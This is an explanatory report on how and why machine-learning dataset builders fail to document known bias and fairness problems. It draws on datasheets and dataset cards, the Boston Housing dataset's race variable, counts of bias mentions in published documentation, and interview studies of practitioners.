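# Why data scientists under-document known bias and fairness problems in the datasets they build

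## What does it mean to document bias in a dataset?

Machine learning produces software that predicts or classifies by fitting it to examples instead of having a programmer write the rules. The examples make up a dataset, such as photographs with names attached or past loans with a note of who repaid. Many people who train models download their data or take it over from another team, so what they know about its faults is mostly what somebody wrote down. Dataset builders often write little about fairness, and at least some know more than they write, as one data scientist admitted to interviewers in a 2022 study.

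Here, a dataset builder is anyone who collects, labels, cleans or combines data that others will use to train or test a model. A dataset user is anyone who trains, tests or audits a model with data that someone else built. A fairness problem is a property of a dataset that can make a model treat some groups of people worse than others. It is known if at least one builder was aware of it when writing the documentation or while an update was still possible. The documentation gap is the set of known problems that builders have not written down where dataset users can read them.

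### How bias gets from data into a model

Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Someone collects records of past loans, decides which columns to keep, and labels each loan with the outcome the model has to predict, repaid or defaulted. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and the team then tests the model on records held back from training. Those records usually come from the same source as the training records and share their faults, so a model that reproduces a fault can still score well.

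Underrepresentation, one such fault, means that a group's share of the data is smaller than its share of the people the model will be used on. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs for testing face recognition, only 22.5% of the people are women.

Label bias means the recorded outcome is wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. If managers have marked women down for work they would have praised in men, a model trained on those ratings will reproduce the lower marks.

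A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law restricts discrimination. A proxy is a variable that reveals a protected attribute without recording it directly. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode reveals a good deal about an applicant's race, even after the builder deletes the race column.

Researchers have formal measures of bias, but a written note can be useful without one. A sentence such as "few of these photographs show women" gives the dataset user something to check.

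### Datasheets, data statements and cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) borrows its idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset is a fixed list of questions with the builder's answers. The questions follow seven stages of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. The builder should read all the questions before collecting any data and answer each group at the relevant stage.

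"Datasheets for Datasets" was meant to make builders think about their assumptions and possible harms while they could still change course, so it opposed automating the process. It was also meant to help dataset users judge whether the data suited their task. Policy makers and the people whose data it is might read a datasheet too. In the composition section, the builder reports how any subpopulations that the dataset identifies, by age or gender for example, are distributed. In the uses section, which addresses fairness most directly, the builder considers whether anything in the make-up or collection of the data could lead to unfair treatment of individuals or groups, and what a later user could do about it.

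People can answer a datasheet's question about unfair treatment without mentioning the bias they know about. Gebru and colleagues filled in an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild themselves, using published sources. They reported that 77.5% of the people in the dataset were male and 83.5% were White, while 8.47% were Black and 1.57% were aged 20 or under. Yet under unfair treatment they wrote, "There is minimal risk for harm: the data was already public," which is an answer about privacy. Elsewhere they refer readers to further limitations and sources of bias at the end of the datasheet, but someone who read only the answer on unfair treatment would come away reassured.

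In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, a way to document language datasets. A general form can miss what matters most about language data, such as which dialect the speakers used and who judged their sentences. In a data statement, the builder of a text or speech dataset describes the people who produced the language and the people who labelled it. Gebru and colleagues mention the labellers' native language and socioeconomic status as details worth recording. Bender and Friedman hoped that these descriptions would help people who build or test language systems with the data to reduce bias in those systems and do better science.

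A dataset card is the page that describes a dataset on a sharing site such as Hugging Face. The card is usually written by whoever uploads the dataset, who may not have collected the data. It is meant to help people decide whether to download the dataset by showing them quickly what the data contains and what it is good for. Sites and repositories also have a metadata schema, a fixed set of fields for describing a dataset, such as its licence, language and size.

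Model cards come one step later, after training. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the uses it is unsuited to, and its test results, broken down by group and by combinations of groups. The combinations matter because a group's average can hide poor results for some of its members. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which the judges saw that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, but missed that the women were White and the Black workers were men. They intended model cards for a range of readers, including software developers, policy makers and people whom the model affects.

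Mitchell and colleagues meant model cards to accompany datasheets and data statements, and they accepted that a developer may be unable to give details of the training data. This division of labour makes sense because a developer can measure that a face detector fails more often on darker-skinned women and report it in the model card, but if the cause lies in how the photographs were gathered, the dataset's builder has to explain it. Model auditors, who run structured checks of whether a model behaves as it should towards different groups, often need that explanation too.

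### The Boston Housing dataset

In 1978 the economists Harrison and Rubinfeld published an estimate of what households around Boston would pay for cleaner air. To isolate the effect of pollution on house prices they had to allow for other things that move prices, and they assembled data on 506 census tracts. One of their variables, B, dealt with race:

B = 1000(Bk − 0.63)²

Here Bk is the proportion of Black residents in the town. B is 396.9 in a town with no Black residents, falls to zero where they make up 63%, and rises to 136.9 where everyone is Black.

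Fairlearn, a project that makes tools for assessing the fairness of models, reprints the economists' reasoning in *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*. They expected house values to fall as the Black share rose from a low level, if White people regarded Black people as undesirable neighbours. At very high shares, they expected market discrimination to push values up again. Fairlearn objects that they gave no evidence for the shape of the curve and no basis for the turning point of 63%. A B value of 100 also fits both a town that is 31% Black and one that is 95% Black, so nobody can recover the original proportion from B alone.

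In a 1978 study of air pollution, the variable B was a control with a stated, if shaky, rationale. The dataset then passed through archives at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Irvine, into scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, where tutorial writers used it to teach house price prediction. The rationale did not accompany the data. In scikit-learn's *Dataset loading utilities*, part of the version 0.23 user guide, the entry for B consists of the formula and a note that Bk is "the proportion of blacks by town". The maintainers added no caution there or in *sklearn.datasets.load_boston*, the version 0.22 page for the function that loads the data, although on that page they did record correcting a single wrong data point.

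The entry for B accurately explained how to compute the variable and that race was an input. It did not explain that the curve encodes a guess about White buyers' prejudice, or that a price model trained on the data can learn that guess and use it. Deleting the column does not solve the problem. Fairlearn points to another variable, LSTAT, the percentage of "lower status" residents, which the economists computed from the share of adults without some high-school education and the share of male workers classed as labourers. Because discriminatory policies may have put more Black residents into that category, LSTAT can act as a proxy for B. To document a fairness problem, a builder has to state which group a model may treat worse, how that would happen, and in which uses it matters.

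The maintainers had heard the complaint early, on the project's mailing list. In *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset*, Reina (2017) called the variable B "incredibly racist" and asked for a different set of house prices, from Ames, Iowa. Andreas Mueller, a maintainer, replied that too many tutorials relied on the Boston data. He also said that developers need data on ethnicity to check automatic decisions for fairness, but granted that the Boston study arguably had a different purpose. In the same thread, Varoquaux (2017) wrote that "the Boston data will not go", arguing that all data about society reveals its inequalities and that refusing to work on such data hides the problem. Nunez-Iglesias (2017) replied that both sides had merit, but hoped that tutorials would mention fair uses of the variable because the potential for abuse and misinterpretation was "enormous".

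The argument for keeping the data was reasonable, but it also supported explaining B. Varoquaux had said in the same message that people need educating about how to run and interpret such analyses. More than three years later, in October 2020, the current release was still version 0.23, which gave the formula for B without explaining it.

*Naive Bias[tm] and Fairness Tooling* (2021) describes tutorials for two analytics tools that both used the Boston data. Boston Consulting Group promoted its tool as a help in making "more ethical decisions", and McKinsey's QuantumBlack suggested that its kind of model might make the world fairer. The post's author attributes the choice of data to habit, since a developer who uses a familiar dataset in a demonstration does not have to explain it. Both teams agreed to change their tutorials as soon as the author pointed out the problem, and one did so within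 a day, so a plain warning beside the data might well have been enough to stop them from using it.

In January 2020, scikit-learn received a new complaint about the Boston housing prices dataset. By October contributors had removed it from the library's own examples and tests, and the maintainer Olivier Grisel asked the mailing list whether to retire the loading function, quietly hide it, or keep it and educate users about the problem. Grisel leaned towards keeping it. Nunez-Iglesias (2020), in *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, leaned the same way, but wanted the message to appear in a warning whenever someone loaded the data, as well as in the function's documentation.

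The maintainers removed the function in two steps. They first marked it for removal in September 2021, according to the official changelog, scikit-learn's *Version 1.0* (2021). On the scikit-learn reference page, they now wrote that the dataset "has an ethical problem". They explained that its authors had built B on the assumption that racial self-segregation raised house prices, without adequately showing that the assumption was valid. They advised against using the dataset except to teach about ethics, and gave code for loading two alternatives. They then removed the function in version 1.2, which the release notes date to December 2022 (scikit-learn, 2022). Fairlearn dates the phasing-out to June 2020, but scikit-learn's own records show that this is too early. Keras, another machine learning library, still distributes the data, and its *Boston Housing price regression dataset* page now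 carries a similar warning.

### Four ways to end up without a warning

A dataset user who finds no usable warning about fairness cannot tell from the page how it came to be that way.

Builders may leave a bias undocumented because they never looked for it. Labeled Faces in the Wild came out in 2007 without figures on race, sex or age. The figures in its datasheet come from a 2014 report, for which crowd workers labelled the images. Gebru and colleagues note that finding unwanted bias often requires demographic labels, which builders may lack for reasons that include people's privacy. The builders of Labeled Faces in the Wild could still have noticed without a survey that their news photographs showed mostly men, but an outsider can only guess whether they did unless they say so.

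The people who build a dataset may know about a bias and not document it. For example, a labeller might tell the team leader that colleagues keep marking one dialect as rude. The leader might agree, but still release the dataset the following week with a page about file formats and no mention of the problem.

Someone may have written the problem down only in an internal ticket, slide or message, where the dataset's users are unlikely to see it. The 2017 argument over B was public, but a student loading the Boston data was also unlikely to see it, having no reason to search a mailing-list archive.

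A published warning about bias may be too vague to use. "The data may contain biases" is true of almost any dataset about people, and readers can't tell from it which groups to check or which uses to avoid.

This report is mainly about builders who know of a problem in their dataset but say nothing, record it only in internal notes, or publish a vague warning. An unexamined dataset is a different case, because its builders have nothing to disclose until somebody measures it. A better form or a stronger duty to disclose helps there only if it also makes them look for problems.

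It can be hard to tell whether a problem was known. Mueller and Varoquaux knew what B contained and denied that it was a reason to drop the data. It still fits the definition of a known problem, because Varoquaux accepted that people could misuse such data to present inequalities as facts of life. This is clear only because scikit-learn's maintainers argue in public and keep dated archives. For most datasets, outsiders can see only the published page, so a count of pages without warnings combines all four cases.

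## How often does published documentation mention bias?

Researchers have found that anywhere from 0.3% to about 60% of published documentation mentions bias. They examined different kinds of pages, chose them in different ways and counted different things as a mention. For datasets, the two broadest counts suggest that only about one in forty on Hugging Face in 2022 and 2023 had anything written in the section for biases and limitations.

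### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face offers uploaders a five-section template for dataset cards. One section, "Considerations for Using the Data", has separate parts for the dataset's social impact, its biases and its other known limitations. Counts of how often documentation on the site mentions bias are mostly based on what people wrote in that section.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) covered all 6,758 datasets on the site on 4 July 2022 and found that 71.52% had no card or an empty one. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 321 of the remaining 1,925 cards and coded whether each section held the right kind of content in full, in part or not at all. The dataset description had some content in 68% of the sampled cards, and the section on considerations had some in 9%.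 If the sample is representative, about 170 datasets, or 2.6% of all those on the site, had any content in the considerations section.

In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face as of 16 March 2023 and found that 30.9% had a non-empty card. They used a program that identified sections by the wording of their headings and checked whether they had any content. An appendix reports that the section on considerations was filled in on 8% of Hugging Face cards and 2% of dataset pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The GitHub figure may be too low because more than half of the headings there were unique, which made them harder for a program to classify.

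The rate on Hugging Face was almost the same, even though the number of datasets had more than tripled and a program had replaced two human readers. That agreement is a good reason to take the estimate for the period, 8% or 9% of cards, seriously.

Popular datasets had much more complete cards. Yang and colleagues found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded cards had all five sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets nobody had downloaded. 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads, and datasets with a non-empty card accounted for 95.0%. Someone who downloaded a dataset in early 2023 was therefore very likely to find a card with it, even though most datasets on the site had none.

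In *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation* (2023), Theron measured the effect of sampling more directly by drawing two samples of 250 datasets from Hugging Face on 16 May 2023. Every dataset had the same chance of selection in the first sample, while datasets with more downloads had a higher chance in the second. He found words related to fairness, citations, annotators or limitations in the cards of 16% of the datasets in the first sample and 71.6% in the second. Only the sampling method differed, and it more than quadrupled the result. The 16% describes what uploaders do, and the 71.6% describes what downloaders come across. Neither figure measures how often cards mention bias, because a card that only explains how to cite the dataset could count.

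Popularity may affect documentation mainly among the most downloaded datasets. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found no significant difference in how fully the sections were filled in between the more downloaded and less downloaded halves of their dataset cards. Even the upper half of a random sample consists largely of little-known datasets, and their builders seem to write about as little as those in the lower half.

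### Complete cards with nothing useful in them

The 86.0% figure is the most favorable in this literature, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of its paper. If 86 of the top 100 cards had something in all five sections, at least 86 had something under considerations, yet Yang and colleagues describe that section as rarely completed, regardless of a card's popularity. By their test, 29% of all cards were complete, which is inconsistent with the 8% in the appendix unless the two figures use different standards. The test probably counted some sections that contained only leftover template text. In Lang Oreamuno and colleagues' sample, every card had the top-level headings because Hugging Face supplies them, but about nine in ten had no content under considerations.

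Word counts point the same way. In the 100 most downloaded cards, the description took up 36.2% of the text, the structure of the data 33.6%, and considerations 2.1%. In a card of 1,000 words that would leave 21 words for social impact, bias and every other limitation. When people did write something in the section, they wrote 98 words on average, so a good many of the top cards must have had next to nothing there. (Yang and colleagues write at one point that about 2% of cards contain the section. This looks like a slip for the share of text, and anyone quoting the paper should check which of the two is meant.)

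Even when these sections contain real text, it may have little to do with bias. Yang and colleagues sorted the sentences in them by topic and printed examples. Under social impact, one uploader wrote that adding a Spanish resource may help others with their research and teaching. Under limitations, another warned that labels on satellite images were less accurate for single pixels. A third card did address bias, but only to warn that "the social biases of the time" might turn up in the data. By contrast, the card for one speech dataset reports that women make up less than half of the speakers in most of its languages. A dataset user can act on that, for instance by testing a speech recogniser separately on women's voices.

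A card could pass every one of these counts and still be useless. Suppose a team records speech in a language with few existing datasets and knows that four in five speakers are men from the capital. In the social impact section, they write that the data will support research on a neglected language. Under biases, they write that recordings may reflect the biases of the speakers, and under limitations, that some recordings contain background noise. A program would find text under every heading, and a human coder would probably mark the section as fully documented because each entry matches its title. But a dataset user would not learn that most of the speakers are men from the capital. The answer about privacy in the Labeled Faces in the Wild datasheet was a real but milder case.

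### Model cards

Counts of model cards that mention bias vary even more widely than those for datasets, and an entry on bias in a model card may cover the model's behaviour but not the data. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues also sorted the sections of 378 randomly sampled model cards from July 2022 into the categories of the original model card proposal. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations.

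Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, did a keyword search of the 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found a section on limitations in 17.4%. They then analysed the topics of these sections. Limitations of the data, including biased training data and thin coverage, came up in 30.1% of them, or about 5% of all cards. Other developers wrote about bias in the model itself, for example that it might have inherited the biases of an earlier model it was built on.

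Popular models were again more likely to have a section on limitations, and 39.0% of the 100 most downloaded had one. But 89.2% of those sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not for production use, compared with 11.6% of limitations sections overall. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't indicate who could be harmed or why.

The highest figure is also the most recent. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang examined 100 Hugging Face cards for models of varied types and sizes, and coded each of 11 topics as detailed, mentioned only or absent. Bias and fairness came up in about 60% of the cards, while more than 90% described the model's architecture. Few developers discussed bias in depth.

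The rise from 0.3% to 60% over three years is not good evidence of progress, because the two studies used different samples and criteria. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues looked for a separate section on bias in a random sample. Mamirov and colleagues accepted a passing statement, in cards they had selected to cover a range of models. They also found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, so a search for particular headings could easily miss a discussion of bias. Counting mentions can also overstate disclosure, because it includes boilerplate. The RiskRAG project found that only 14% of model cards mention risks and that 96% of those copy their text.

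### Papers that introduce datasets

Many builders publish a paper about their dataset, which has more room than a card and goes through review. In *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024) examined 4,041 such papers published in the journals *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief* between 2015 and June 2023. They used a language model to help find mentions of "social concerns" (biases, privacy problems and sensitive content), but only in the 16.5% of papers with data about people. This makes their figure easier to interpret than the Hugging Face ones, which include datasets with no people in them.

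Only 12.35% of the papers about people, or roughly 80, raised any social concern, most often bias. One of the better entries came from a dataset of hospital records, whose builders explained both the cause and the direction of the error. They wrote that clinical databases contain more people with existing conditions, so the data overstates how common those conditions are in the general population.

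Giner-Miguelez and colleagues then ran the same analysis on 232 dataset papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference with a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. The figure for these papers was 58.36%. The conference encouraged authors to attach documentation similar to a datasheet, and 90.95% of the papers had an attachment. The researchers counted an entry as present even if it was thin or incomplete.

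*The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) judged papers from the same track and the same years much more harshly. It assessed 60 datasets published from 2021 to 2023, using the first 30 to develop the scoring and the last 30 for the results. Its rubric has 18 elements, each with a minimum standard and, for papers that meet it, a "standard of excellence". Every paper met the minimum for explaining the dataset's purpose. On ethics, fewer than 20% earned even a partial score at the higher standard. Papers that documented consent mostly did only what the ethics checklist required.

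This rubric doesn't score bias separately, and its ethics element is largely about consent and weighing harms against benefits. The gap between 58.36% and "fewer than 20%" is therefore partly due to a difference in subject and partly due to a difference in what earns credit. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues accept a sentence on bias, while Bhardwaj and colleagues look for some reflection.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found no sign of improvement. The median paper met the minimum on 78% of the elements in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023, although the conference had tightened its requirements. The sample was only ten papers a year, so this is weak evidence of an actual decline. They also found that the use of datasheets and similar forms fell from 80% to 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the attachments that Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found for nine papers in ten.

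How builders obtained their data may matter as much as where they published. In *TEDI* (May 2025), Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues at Sony AI analysed the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices, most of them well cited. They read papers, datasheets and websites, which gave them more sources than studies that look only at dataset cards. Their framework has 143 questions of the form "Does the document mention...?", grouped into categories such as consent, privacy and representation.

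None of the 143 questions explicitly mentions bias. The closest category is representation, which has nine questions on matters such as population statistics, coverage across groups and safeguards for vulnerable people. Hutiri and colleagues counted a dataset as covering this category if the answer to any of the nine was yes. A dataset could therefore count if its paper explained why each speaker's age was recorded, even if the paper didn't mention whether older speakers were missing. Hutiri and colleagues call their analysis the most optimistic view of the documentation.

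Even so, representation came up in the documentation for just over half of the datasets whose builders had recorded people directly, and for slightly under half of those built by crowdsourcing, where contributors send in recordings or labels. Documentation for datasets scraped from the internet contained almost nothing on representation or any other ethical category except licensing. Scraping was also the main method for datasets of more than 1,000 hours, so the largest datasets tended to have the least ethical documentation.

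The difference between recorded and scraped data has a partly innocent explanation. A team that records speakers in a studio knows who they are and can easily report how many were women. A team that downloads thousands of hours of video from YouTube has voices without names or ages. It has no figures to withhold, though it could still warn users that it does not know who is speaking.

### Comparing the figures

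The table below gives the main counts and what each group of researchers accepted as a mention of bias. Most of the counts come from Hugging Face, though Rondina and colleagues compared documentation across four repositories.

| Source | Date of the documents | What they examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 321 random non-empty dataset cards | Any fitting text under considerations | 9% |
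| Yang and colleagues | March 2023 | Non-empty dataset cards | Considerations section filled in | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues | March 2023 | 100 most downloaded dataset cards | All five sections present | 86.0% |
| Theron | May 2023 | 250 datasets, equal chances | Words on fairness, citations, annotators or limitations | 16% |
| Theron | May 2023 | 250 datasets, weighted by downloads | The same words | 71.6% |
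| Giner-Miguelez and colleagues | 2015–2023 | Journal papers with data about people | Any mention of bias, privacy or sensitivity | 12.35% |
| Giner-Miguelez and colleagues | 2021–2023 | 232 NeurIPS dataset papers | The same | 58.36% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 model cards | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 selected model cards | Any mention of bias or fairness | About 60% |

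The high figures come from popular datasets, a conference that encouraged documentation, or model cards that researchers had selected. The low ones come from broad samples of what people had uploaded or submitted to a journal. The 8% or 9% better reflects how dataset builders in general behave, and about 70% of datasets had no card to begin with. The higher figures are more relevant to a user choosing among famous datasets, but they mostly measure whether a card has the expected parts.

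Each of these shares is an upper limit on the share of datasets with a warning specific enough to act on, which would be a more useful figure. None of the studies in the table measured that for datasets. Mamirov and colleagues came closest by separating detailed entries from mere mentions, but they did so for models.

The low figures also need correcting, because they should exclude datasets that may have no fairness problem to report, such as collections of chess games or galaxy images. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues excluded such datasets from their count of journal papers, and nearly nine papers in ten still raised no social concern. Irrelevant datasets are therefore unlikely to explain most of the omissions.

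### Counts since 2025

The Hugging Face counts of datasets are more than three years old and describe a much smaller field. By 2026, more than 700,000 datasets on Hugging Face, Kaggle and other sites had descriptions in Croissant, a machine-readable metadata schema, according to *CroissantMiner* (2026). An extension to Croissant adds 20 fields on responsible use, including one for biases. But the sites generate the descriptions automatically from the data files, which contain no statement about bias. *CroissantMiner* reports that these descriptions cover only structural fields, and that known biases appear only in the papers introducing the datasets.

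Better automation alone will not fill in the fields on responsible use. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that infers column names, data types and file sizes with high accuracy on the dataset builder's own computer. The tool includes the responsible-use fields only if a person supplies the text.

In 2025 NeurIPS began requiring a Croissant metadata file for datasets. In its review of that year's track, NeurIPS reports that fewer than 1% of initial submissions lacked the dataset's name and 11.9% lacked licence information, but that use of the responsible-AI extension "remained minimal", without giving a percentage. People searching the metadata for datasets with a known bias would therefore have found very few. Authors may still have been writing about bias in their papers, where Giner-Miguelez and colleagues had found social concerns more than half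 the time.

The rules changed again in May 2026, when Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submission must include a minimum set of these fields, including limitations and potential biases. Reviewers will see a flag on any submission without them. Authors can link to the relevant part of their paper where necessary. If the rule works, nearly every NeurIPS dataset will soon have an entry on bias, so researchers will have to read the entries instead of counting them.

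### Whether the builder knew

Readers cannot tell from an empty section whether the builder knew of a problem, or whether there was one. Hutiri and colleagues state that a "no" in their scoring means only that the documentation lacks the information. Similarly, a dataset can score "yes" on representation without being representative.

Some of the missing information exists elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (2026) points out that earlier counts mostly examined single documents without checking related ones. If a builder describes a bias in a paper but leaves the dataset card blank, a count based on the card records an omission. Someone who reads only the card does miss the information, but the builder has not hidden it.

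Builders can also have good reasons for a gap in their documentation. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 25 language-specific datasets, some of them collections of hate speech. Several lacked a measure of agreement between labellers. Measuring agreement means showing the same abusive message to more than one person, and some teams had left it out to protect their labellers. The audit also found that unusually open builders were easier to fault, because they had described their datasets well enough for someone to see what was missing. A team that disclosed less might have worse data but receive less criticism.

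Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that reading documentation can't replace talking to the people who made the dataset. Few teams leave a public record like scikit-learn's mailing list, so a researcher who wants to know what a team left out of its documentation has to ask the team.

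## Do dataset builders know about the problems they leave out?

Some dataset builders know about problems in their data. Practitioners have told interviewers about gaps and imbalances in their own datasets, and one data scientist said that data scientists fall short in documenting bias they know about. Researchers have also seen builders skip the documentation questions where such bias would be reported, or answer them in one word. But the interviews do not show, for any one dataset, that a builder knew of a particular problem and left it out.

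### Fourteen practitioners and a datasheet

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues gave 14 practitioners at one large, unnamed technology company a datasheet to fill in and then asked them about it. The participants came from four teams, and most were data scientists, machine learning scientists or software engineers. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft, and two had helped write "Datasheets for Datasets".

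The researchers interviewed everyone twice in the summer of 2020, in 28 interviews totaling just over 23 hours. In the first interview, they asked how people documented data at the time. They then sent each person a 15-page form with the 51 datasheet questions and a well-executed example, and asked them to describe a dataset they had worked with recently. In the second interview, two weeks later on average, they asked how filling in the form had gone.

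Participants completed 12 datasheets, but two described the same dataset in almost the same words, which left 11 to analyse. Only one of the 11 gave detailed answers throughout. The software engineer who wrote it spent five or six hours on the exercise, but only one or two writing the answers. Others took between half an hour and three hours. Many gave short answers even where the form called for a description, and one data scientist expected to get by with a "minimal amount of information and still be okay".

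Another data scientist told the interviewers that "we fall short in terms of documenting known bias in a dataset". The word "known" rules out the explanation that nobody had looked. But the speaker was talking about data scientists in general and named no specific dataset or bias, and Heger and colleagues quote nobody else making the same point.

The same data scientist said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," and balked at a question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's potential impact on the people in it. The data scientist thought builders should document only the approved uses, since people could abuse any data. Someone can evidently believe that known bias goes undocumented and still resist the sort of question that would reveal it.

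Several participants had trouble with the datasheet's question about unfair treatment. One called it "too broad", another found it "hard to think of future uses", and a third objected that they "cannot predict the future". The next question is whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for. Five people answered with some version of "no". Others mentioned only uses that policies or regulations prohibited, such as targeting advertisements at individuals.

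These answers are weak evidence that builders concealed problems. A builder might call the question too broad to avoid documenting a known bias, or because they had never thought about it. "No" may also have been the right answer for some of the datasets, which ranged from snippets of text to aggregate business metrics. Some participants may have missed the words "unfair treatment", which come in the second part of the question, because most tended to answer only the first part of each question.

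Dataset builders can report a known bias without predicting how the dataset will be used. For example, a builder who knows that a speech dataset contains few older speakers can write that down, and later users can work out whether it matters for their voice assistant or dictation program.

Many participants did not connect the questions with fairness or other harms until the interviewers prompted them, sometimes more than once. Even a participant trained as their team's contact for responsible AI raised the subject only after prompting. A builder may therefore leave out a bias without meaning to hide it, because they know the fact but do not see it as a fairness problem. For example, they might know that everyone in a usage log owns an expensive phone but think of this as a detail about the hardware.

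Most participants also wrote for themselves. One described their documentation as "The minimum requirement. Yeah, for my own reference," and a software engineer said that the team had "never thought to document" its data so that outsiders could understand it without asking. People writing notes for themselves have little reason to record a bias they already remember. All but two participants had chosen a dataset that stayed inside the company, so most had no outside readers. One software engineer, however, saw datasheets as protection for colleagues who "don't want to be hauled up in front of a disciplinary committee" over a mistake.

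Participants who did not know an answer often left it blank or wrote that they were unsure. A research intern admitted not taking the time to look up unfamiliar terms, and a data scientist did not know whether finding the answers was part of the job. Only one participant asked someone else to confirm an answer, so colleagues may well have known some of the answers that participants left blank.

Heger and colleagues stress that the exercise was artificial. They gave participants all the questions at once, although Gebru and colleagues had meant builders to adapt the list and answer in stages, and participants had little reason to spend long on a form for a study. A more serious limit here is that the researchers compared the answers with what people said in interviews, not with the data, and had no independent list of each dataset's problems. They could tell that an answer was thin, but not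 whether it left out something the builder knew. The study is therefore strong evidence of omission, but its only evidence that builders knew what they were omitting is one general remark.

### What practitioners say about their own data

In two other studies, researchers asked about fairness directly and heard much more about it. In the older one, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams and surveyed 267 practitioners. They asked 63% of the survey respondents whether their team had found potential fairness issues in its products, and 49% of those asked said yes. Among the rest, 80% suspected there might be issues they had not detected, and 55% thought such issues probably or definitely existed. Altogether, about nine in ten of those who answered had either found a fairness issue or suspected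 one.

That figure is probably too high for the industry as a whole. The researchers recruited through contacts and online communities, and for the interviews they sought out teams whose products had been in the news for unfairness. They acknowledge that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. The survey question was also about products, and a product can treat people unfairly for reasons unrelated to its data.

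Some of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed traced fairness problems to the data. An engineer working on automated essay scoring said that the data collection team supplied very few high-scoring essays by African American students, so the model had few examples of such students doing well. Another team found that its image captioning system often labelled female doctors as nurses, and attributed this to imbalances in the training data. These are known problems in the sense used here, but Holstein and colleagues don't report whether anyone recorded them for the next user of the data, so the interviews show awareness of the problems without establishing whether they were left out of the documentation.

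A team that finds a gap in its data may also fill it. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness issue, 73% had collected more training data. If that fixed the problem in the dataset, an entry for it under known biases would have been out of date.

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries. They did not mention fairness when recruiting, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Half still gave an example of a fairness concern about the quality, balance or representativeness of data. One developer had worked with a dataset that came mostly from Hispanic people. An AI engineer described data from the United States that did not suit Black people in Ecuador, where the model kept making mistakes on people with dark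 skin.

Whether a group is underrepresented depends on where somebody uses the model, and in the Ecuadorian example the American builders may never have imagined a use in Ecuador. A later user can discover a problem that did not exist for the builders' intended purpose. It would be unfair to fault the original documentation for omitting such a problem, though a note on where the data came from would have helped.

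The interviewers partly shaped these answers. They asked everyone for an example of a fairness concern and explained the term to those who did not know it. One participant was hearing about fairness for the first time, and another thought a model trained on COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. Some participants may have recognised an imbalance as a fairness concern only during the interview.

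Boufaied and colleagues also asked how teams documented fairness requirements, the conditions a system must meet to count as fair. Eleven participants used shared platforms such as Jira or an internal wiki, but ten reported no official documentation. One of the ten said everything went through internal meetings.

Four people in the study described a problem with their data and also reported no official documentation of fairness requirements. One of them, a data scientist in telecommunications, had data in which most people had high incomes and only a few had low ones, which made it difficult to train the model. That comes close to a known fairness problem that went unrecorded, but a fairness requirement is a goal for the finished system, and a team that never writes such goals down may still describe an imbalance on the dataset's own page. Also, not every imbalance is a fairness problem.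 Another of the four had data on more patients than healthy people, which makes a model harder to train but need not put any social group at a disadvantage. The study therefore shows that some people who knew of problems in their data lacked official documentation of fairness requirements, but it doesn't establish that they left those problems unrecorded.

### Knowledge that gets lost on the way

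In a large organisation, several people may each know part of a problem without anyone knowing all of it. The data scientists whom Heger and colleagues interviewed mostly worked with processed data, and many could not say how or when their co-workers had collected it. They relied on those co-workers to have collected it properly. Software engineers tended to work closer to the source of the data and had trouble with the questions about cleaning and labelling.

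Suppose the collecting team knows that its app runs only on newer phones, and the modelling team knows that its predictions are poor for customers on low incomes. Together these facts would explain the failure, but each team could fill in its half of a datasheet honestly and leave the connection out. Holstein and colleagues found that 52% of the respondents they asked thought tools to help model developers and data collectors communicate would be very or extremely useful.

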